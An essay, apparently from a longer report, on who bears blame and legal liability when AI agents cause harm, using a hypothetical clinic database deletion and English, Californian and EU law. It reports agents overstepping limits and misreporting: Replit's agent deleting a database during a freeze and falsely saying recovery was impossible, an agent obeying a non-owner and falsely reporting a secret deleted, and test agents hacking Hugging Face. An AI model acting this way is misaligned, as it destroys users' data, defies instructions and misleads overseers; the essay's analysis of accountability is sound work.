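Employers, journalists and jurors usually judge an accident without having used the system. Most of the older experiments on such judgments concern cars. In 2021, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reported that 198 people who read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash blamed a machine driver more than a human driver for the same mistake. A year later, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reported that when a person and an automated system shared the driving, readers mainly blamed the person, even if they accepted that the person had become less able to intervene.

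These results are compatible, because the first experiment compared drivers of different cars and the second asked about two parties in the same car. The second experiment is closer to the situation in the clinic. The 2022 paper also cites research in which people shifted blame from the driver to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch. Having a control can therefore attract blame even when the person is poorly placed to use it. An "approve" button may have the same effect, though experiments on cars cannot establish that.

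*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that mentioning an AI system's developer lowered people's ratings of the human user's part in a harm but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. If the first report of the clinic's loss mentions only the administrator and "an AI agent", readers may judge the administrator more harshly than if it also mentions Planwright.

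People also separate blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. The study itself examines whom jurors blame when they can no longer blame the AI. An investigator is in that position from the start, because blaming C leaves nobody who can apologise or pay. The investigator can use such surveys to watch for common biases, but not to establish what the administrator deserves.

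### A user whose refusal had no effect

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

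SaaStr writes that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters during the freeze. The Register mentions the eleven warnings after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The reports agree on the main point, that he had forbidden changes and the agent made them. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried and was able to restore it.

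Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV, and Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. In practice, Replit accepted the fault, because Masad's response committed the company to repairs and a payment. The agent also apologized for "a catastrophic failure on my part", but its apology didn't commit it to anything.

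Lemkin had refused the deletion in advance, but only in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced his refusal. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about not having realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. A professional developer might have checked. But Replit sold its product to people who cannot program and advertised it as the safest place to create software this way, so it could hardly expect them to check.

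Lemkin could have learned more about recovery. Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. He told Fortune that with what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. He kept using the agent after the deletion, and on 20 July it broke another freeze. If it had destroyed live data again that day, he would have deserved some of the blame, because by then he knew that it might not follow his instructions.

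### An approval from the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to it.

In the first case study, a researcher called Natalie shared a made-up password with Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, and asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After Natalie pressed Ash, it offered to reset its entire email setup, which it described as a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, then approved again when Ash checked with her, and Ash carried out the reset. Nobody had asked Chris, who had to reinstall the mail system. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the email was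 still on the provider's server.

An approval from someone without authority shouldn't count, however well informed that person is. Ash warned Natalie that the step was drastic, asked her twice and received a clear answer each time, which is good by the standards of most approval screens. But she had no authority over Chris's mail system and nothing to lose if it disappeared.

Natalie was taking part in an experiment that invited her to break things. Outside an experiment, a stranger who twice approved a "nuclear" reset of somebody else's account would deserve blame for the damage. Whoever gave the agent the power to wipe its email without limiting whose approval it could accept would also deserve some of the blame. Shapira and colleagues do not settle who is responsible, but their second case study suggests that the problem went beyond a single mistake by one agent. Two other agents carried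 out most of the requests they received from people who did not own them, and Ash gave a file of 124 email records to another researcher who was not its owner.

The clinic's administrator did have authority over the storage but, as with Natalie, most of the harm fell on other people. An approver who will not suffer from a mistake has less reason to look for it, so for a live medical database the clinic could also require approval from someone who uses it daily, such as a receptionist.

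### Four tests for an approver

To judge an approver fairly, an investigator needs to know what the screen showed, how much time the approver had, what they could refuse, and what consequences they would have faced for refusing. These facts can completely change the verdict.

The list on the screen did not show that B had skipped its check, so the administrator is not to blame for missing that. The names on the list matter more in judging the administrator. If one entry read "appointment database", anyone who works at a clinic should have stopped there, whether or not there was a backup, but if it read "vol-07", the administrator had no way to recognise it.

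How much blame an approver deserves depends partly on how much time they had. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 to 39 seconds to judge one well-documented request. At that pace, a list of 200 stores would take about two hours. If the clinic expected an answer within ten minutes, most of the blame for a careless approval belongs to whoever set that deadline. If the list had four entries and the administrator approved it in three seconds despite having the afternoon free, the administrator has no such excuse. The log should therefore record how long the list was open as well as who approved it.

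Unlike Lemkin, the administrator could have stopped the deletion, since C acted only on an approved list. But an approver who must accept or reject all 200 entries together has less control than one who can remove a single entry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. With that option, the administrator could have told the orchestrator to archive data and never delete it.

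Rejecting the list would have meant paying the old storage bill for a little longer, which is minor compared with a deletion that nobody could reverse. The approval would be easier to excuse if a manager had threatened to dismiss the administrator for missing the target, or if the orchestrator asked for approval so often that checking every request would have left no time for other work.

If the names were unreadable, the list was short, and the administrator was free to reject it, then approving a permanent deletion without asking what "vol-07" contained was a small fault. It was smaller still if Planwright had advertised a backup check, because the administrator could reasonably assume that the check had been done. Planwright has less of an excuse, because a company that sells such agents should know that people approve nearly everything, yet it accepted a click in place of the check that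 B had skipped. If the list plainly showed "appointment database", the administrator shares the blame, but Planwright's share is no smaller, because the backup check was meant to catch hurried approvals.

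## Deciding who is legally liable

A court can make a company pay for a harm even if it was blameless, and a careless company may owe nothing if the law does not cover the loss. After the clinic's accident, patients whose health suffered would probably sue the clinic, and some might sue Planwright too. The clinic would want Planwright or Storesift to pay for rebuilding the appointment records and for any compensation it owes the patients.

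In each claim, a court would ask whether the parties had a contract, whether someone failed to take reasonable care, whether a product was defective, whether the failure caused the loss, and whether anyone is legally responsible for someone else's act. The answers depend partly on where the clinic is.

For England and Wales, the best guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains that the statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but they have decided few cases about AI so far, and lawyers quoted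 in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without new liability rules. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the reasoning, an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so a court has to look to the people and organisations that built, deployed or used it.

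### Was there a contract?

The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability between companies in an AI supply chain. The clinic's lawyers would therefore start with what Planwright promised in its contract. If Planwright guaranteed that the orchestrator would delete nothing without a verified backup, the clinic would only have to show that Planwright broke this promise, however careful its engineers had been. If Planwright promised only reasonable care, the clinic would have to prove that Planwright had been careless.

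Planwright's terms may also limit how much it has to pay, for example to one year's fees. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English business generally can't use a contract to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A clause limiting its liability for other negligent losses must be reasonable. A clinic that had no chance to negotiate could argue that a cap far below the likely damage was unreasonable.

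Companies often use such terms to leave the risk with the customer. JPMorgan, for instance, makes customers bear losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Liability also depends on who bought subagent A. If Planwright bought it from Storesift and resold it as part of the product, the clinic can claim against Planwright for the wrong mark, and Planwright can then claim against Storesift. If the clinic bought A separately, Planwright will reply that it never promised anything about Storesift's software.

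The patients have no contract with either company, and National Health Service patients usually have none with the clinic. They have to rely on other parts of the law.

### Did someone fail to take reasonable care?

Without a contract, a claim under English law would usually be for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable loss. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is another reason the clinic's own claim depends so much on its contract.

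The taskforce considers careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable than the makers of general-purpose models, who can't foresee every use. Planwright sells a product that deletes stored data, so it has a much weaker excuse than the company that supplies the underlying model.

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons infer that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

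A company that sells an agent to work unsupervised has more reason to build in safeguards, because it knows nobody will be watching. This goes against the common intuition that a developer has less to answer for as its system becomes more independent. Planwright is unlikely to benefit from the exception for unforeseeable acts, because it could foresee that C might delete live data after a skipped check.

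The clinic was careless too, because it kept no backup of a database it used every day. An English court can reduce a claimant's damages for contributory negligence, though never to zero. The taskforce's examples of such negligence include a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear. If the clinic lost £200,000 and the court judged it a quarter responsible, it would receive £150,000. The patients' damages would stay the same, since the missing backup was not their fault.

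California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), but they may present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities.

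If the clinic were in California, the section would divide Planwright's possible arguments as follows.

| Planwright's argument | Allowed? |
| :- | :- |
| The orchestrator chose to delete the database by itself, so Planwright is not liable | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that B would skip its check | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The administrator would have approved the list whatever B reported | Yes, as evidence about causation |
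| Storesift tested A badly | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly, covering machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. The definition includes an orchestrator built on a language model and arguably an HTN planner.

Users also lose the defence that the AI acted alone. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If that person had sued him in California, he could not have used this defence, but he could have argued that he had no reason to expect what the agent did.

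Lawyers at Baker Botts call the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but does not make anyone liable, so a patient would still have to prove negligence or some other claim. Although a company may not argue that "the agent acted by itself", it may still make the similar argument that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act that way. A Californian court would therefore probably spend most of its time on foreseeability, as an English court would under the taskforce's exception.

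### Was a product defective?

Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in a product caused the harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. The new rules apply to products that enter the market or first go into use after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If the clinic were in the EU, the rules that apply could therefore depend on when Planwright first sold its product.

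A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An occasional error doesn't automatically make a product defective. A court must consider, among other things, the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and whether it can learn after its sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. B exists only to stop the orchestrator from deleting data that has no backup, so its skipped check would count heavily against Planwright. Planwright might reply that a tool for managing storage has little to do with anyone's physical safety, but this argument is weaker because it sold the tool to clinics.

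The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only when a natural person, meaning a human being, suffers them.

| Loss | Covered? |
| :- | :- |
| A patient's illness gets worse because of missed treatment | Yes |
| A patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A patient makes a wasted journey but suffers no injury | No |
| The clinic loses its appointment records | No, because it used them for professional purposes |
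| The clinic loses income | No, because it is an organisation |

The clinic would therefore have to use its contract or national law. The patients have a much better position, because they can ask the court to order Planwright to disclose evidence once they have shown that their claim is plausible. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume some of these in certain situations:

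- It presumes a defect if Planwright fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

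Planwright can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence is unlikely to work here, because Planwright could have tested B and discovered that it skips checks.

The administrator's approval would not reduce what Planwright owes the patients. Under the directive, neither a third party's act or omission nor a contract term reduces a manufacturer's liability. If Planwright and Storesift are both liable for the same injury, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can seek a share from the other. But if Storesift is a small software firm and Planwright agreed in their contract not to seek a share, Planwright bears the whole cost.

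Patients elsewhere would find strict liability harder to use. According to the taskforce, the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably applies to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. The taskforce concludes that if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so in this case the patients would bear it. The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act should treat software.

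Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its system. Negligence is harder to prove while AI has few settled standards of care, but Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

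The EU's rules leave a gap for losses that a defective-product claim doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about what the withdrawal left unresolved. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties disagree about whether to revive such rules. A Green member argued that AI should not get special treatment for being innovative, any more than a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

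### Did the failure cause the loss?

English courts normally use the but-for test. For the clinic, this means finding out what would have happened if B had done its check. If the orchestrator would have passed on the result and the administrator would then have refused, B's omission meets the test. If C would have deleted everything regardless, the omission made no difference, and the clinic would have to rely on the fault in the sequence.

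The taskforce accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what it would have done, but notes that this difficulty may not be unique to AI. Planwright could replay the run with B's check in place if it still had the same versions of the agents.

Several failures may also have combined to cause the harm. The final version of the statement discusses material contribution to damage, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*. Under this principle, an English court can sometimes hold a defendant liable for contributing significantly to a harm even if the claimant can't prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's failure.

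A later act can break the chain of causation. The taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone with its knife, because the criminal made an independent decision. Similarly, an AI developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse.

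Planwright might argue that the orchestrator's choice broke the chain of causation in the same way. The taskforce recognises that an autonomous act resembles a human decision in substance, but if that were enough to break the chain, there might be nobody left to hold liable. This is partly why it expects developers and deployers to be liable for foreseeable acts. Planwright would have a better chance arguing that the administrator's approval broke the chain, since the administrator is a person. But the approval step was part of Planwright's own design, and the screen did not mention the skipped check, so a court would probably treat the approval as one more cause of the loss.

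Patients must also prove that the missed appointment harmed them. Someone who missed a check-up and was healthy a month later has lost nothing that a court would compensate. A patient who missed chemotherapy would need medical evidence that the delay probably made the illness worse.

Courts can sometimes infer a failure from the accident itself. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. Deleting a live medical database that had no backup could support a similar inference against Planwright.

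### Does anyone answer for another's act?

If the administrator was careless in approving the list, the clinic may be vicariously liable as the employer. It cannot be vicariously liable for C, because the rule covers only wrongs by another person and C is not a person, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

English law also recognises non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when it gives the work to someone else. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault, but it can ask a court to make the developer contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

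The clinic might have the same kind of duty, but a storage clean-up is further from medical care than a diagnosis is. The patients' lawyers would reply that a clinic cannot treat people safely without knowing when they are due to come in. If the court agreed, ordered the clinic to pay a patient £60,000 and found Planwright two-thirds responsible, the clinic could recover £40,000 from Planwright. The patient would not have to investigate any software. The clinic would have to pursue Planwright, but it has a contract with Planwright and access to at least some of the records.

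### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's, so the main legal question is whether OpenAI is liable for an intrusion that none of its staff ordered.

OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, it published a report admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes new safeguards, including more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

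A company can claim responsibility for an event without accepting liability for it. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

Lawyers looked first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which also lets victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has decided how to measure intent under this law when an AI system carries out an intrusion. It sees the best basis for a case in the provision covering a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a hacking test with deliberately reduced safeguards and a limited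 connection to the outside world.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional, and OpenAI can reply that it meant to keep its models away from other companies' computers. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988 and did more damage than he expected. But Morris wanted his program to spread, so his case helps a plaintiff less than it first appears.

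The same lawyers compare OpenAI's tests with Anthropic's. Anthropic disclosed days later that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and blamed a configuration error that left some tests connected to the internet. A company that didn't know about the connection is harder to call reckless than one that chose to weaken its safeguards, although both may have been negligent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered, and who approved it. A careful company can use this record to defend itself, but a plaintiff could also use it to identify whose decision to examine.

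A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted alone (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit may have trouble relying on AB 316, because the section applies to AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face rather than the nonprofit.

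California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. Bonta blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested the technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

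This approach does not require showing that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, recommend it to all investigators. They argue that asking why a model misbehaved makes the event look new and unpredictable, which helps the company's defence, and that an inquiry should start with what the company's managers decided. By their count, about nine weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning signs and its decision to shut the experiment down. In June, after a monitoring alert, staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

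If that account is right, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable under California law or the taskforce's test. The EU directive would not help Hugging Face even if a similar intrusion happened next year, because Hugging Face is a company and uses its data professionally.

### When several companies supply the subagents

The clinic knew which companies had supplied its agents, but users of systems that add agents while running may not. Suppose Planwright's orchestrator had searched an online marketplace that morning and selected a marking agent from Storesift, a backup checker from a second company and a deleting agent from a third. No person would have been involved in choosing that combination. Anita Srinivasan argues in a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the usual legal rules assume a simpler arrangement.

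Under the *component-parts doctrine* in American product liability, the company that assembles a product is liable for defects in the whole product, while the maker of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or if it helped integrate the part in a way that made the product defective. The doctrine assumes that somebody chose the parts before the sale. If the orchestrator assembles its team at run time, a court has to decide whether Planwright counts as the assembler even though it never saw the team. There is a good case that it does, because Planwright designed the program that chooses the agents and could have limited the choice to agents it had tested.

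The EU directive comes close to this answer. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to connecting the component to its product. Planwright built its orchestrator to connect to other companies' agents, which looks like general consent. But Planwright could argue that it never consented to this particular agent, and the directive does not settle whether general consent is enough.

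*Employer-style liability* requires someone to have authorised the agent to act. The administrator authorised the clean-up, but the orchestrator hired the marking agent, which may have hired another agent. The clinic may not know which agents worked for it. Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence of autonomy. As worded, the law removes it from every company that developed, modified or used a harmful system. The greater problem is that a patient could face three defendants, each still able to blame the other two.

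*Joint liability* can make several wrongdoers answer for the same harm, but the patient first has to prove that each one contributed to it. If the harm came from the way the agents worked together, this requires a record of what passed between them, which most systems with several agents don't keep, according to Srinivasan. She proposes three changes:

1. At every handoff between agents, the system must record which agent acted, its instructions, its outputs and its developer.
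2. Every agent must have an identity that others can verify and trace to a specific developer.
3. Legislators must state how liability falls on companies whose agents joined up without a person choosing the combination.

Technical standards for the first two are under development, so the main thing missing is a legal duty to use them. The EU directive shows why that duty matters. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, its product is presumed defective, but the company only has to disclose evidence it has. If a developer never logged its handoffs, it would have no record of them to disclose, and the patient would have to persuade the court that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect was likely.

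The directive already contains a limited version of the second proposal. If a patient cannot identify a manufacturer or another liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. A marketplace that sells agents might count as a distributor, which would give it a strong reason to know who made them.

Srinivasan lists three possible rules for the third proposal without choosing between them. Suppose a court awards a patient €100,000 and finds Planwright 50 per cent at fault, Storesift 30 per cent and the backup checker's developer, which has gone bankrupt, 20 per cent.

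| Rule | What the patient can recover | Who bears the bankrupt company's €20,000 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Joint and several liability | €100,000, from either solvent company | The solvent companies |
| Liability in proportion to fault | €80,000 | The patient |
| Planwright has primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise | €100,000 from Planwright if it cannot prove otherwise | Planwright |

Proportional liability seems fair to the companies, but it leaves the patient with the risk that one of them can't pay. It also requires estimating each company's share of responsibility, which nobody can do well without records. Joint liability protects the patient better, but only if the patient can prove that at least one solvent company contributed to the harm.

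A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would avoid that problem, and I would choose it for harms like the clinic's. Planwright decides whether its orchestrator keeps a log and which agents the orchestrator may use. If Planwright could escape primary responsibility only by proving what went wrong, it would have a strong reason to keep good records. However, it might stop using agents from small companies that could not afford to compensate it. The presumption would also be unfair if the clinic had added an untested agent against Planwright's instructions, so Planwright should be able to rebut it in such cases.

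*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines whether developers and deployers should be liable when AI agents cause harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements. He sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties.

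His view and Srinivasan's are closer than they seem, because a team of agents from several companies is a complex system. Herbosch and the taskforce are probably right that existing law is enough for the original clinic case. A court could identify the companies, read their contracts and ask why C did not have to wait for B. The same principles would apply to agents hired at run time, but the patient might have no way to prove the necessary facts.

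The companies that make the underlying models may be the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for these companies. Axios reports Lior's view that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contribute to the harm. Placing primary responsibility on the laboratory makes sense if the model has a dangerous tendency that its maker knew about and did not disclose. It would be a poor rule in the clinic's case, because the model's maker could not have known that Planwright would let C start without B's result.

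Until legislators decide, a clinic can obtain some of this protection by contract. Before it lets an orchestrator delegate tasks to other companies' agents, it can require the orchestrator's developer to accept liability for any harm those agents cause, keep a record of every handoff, and carry enough insurance to cover that liability. Patients could not enforce most of these terms themselves, but the clinic would be more likely to be able to afford to compensate them.
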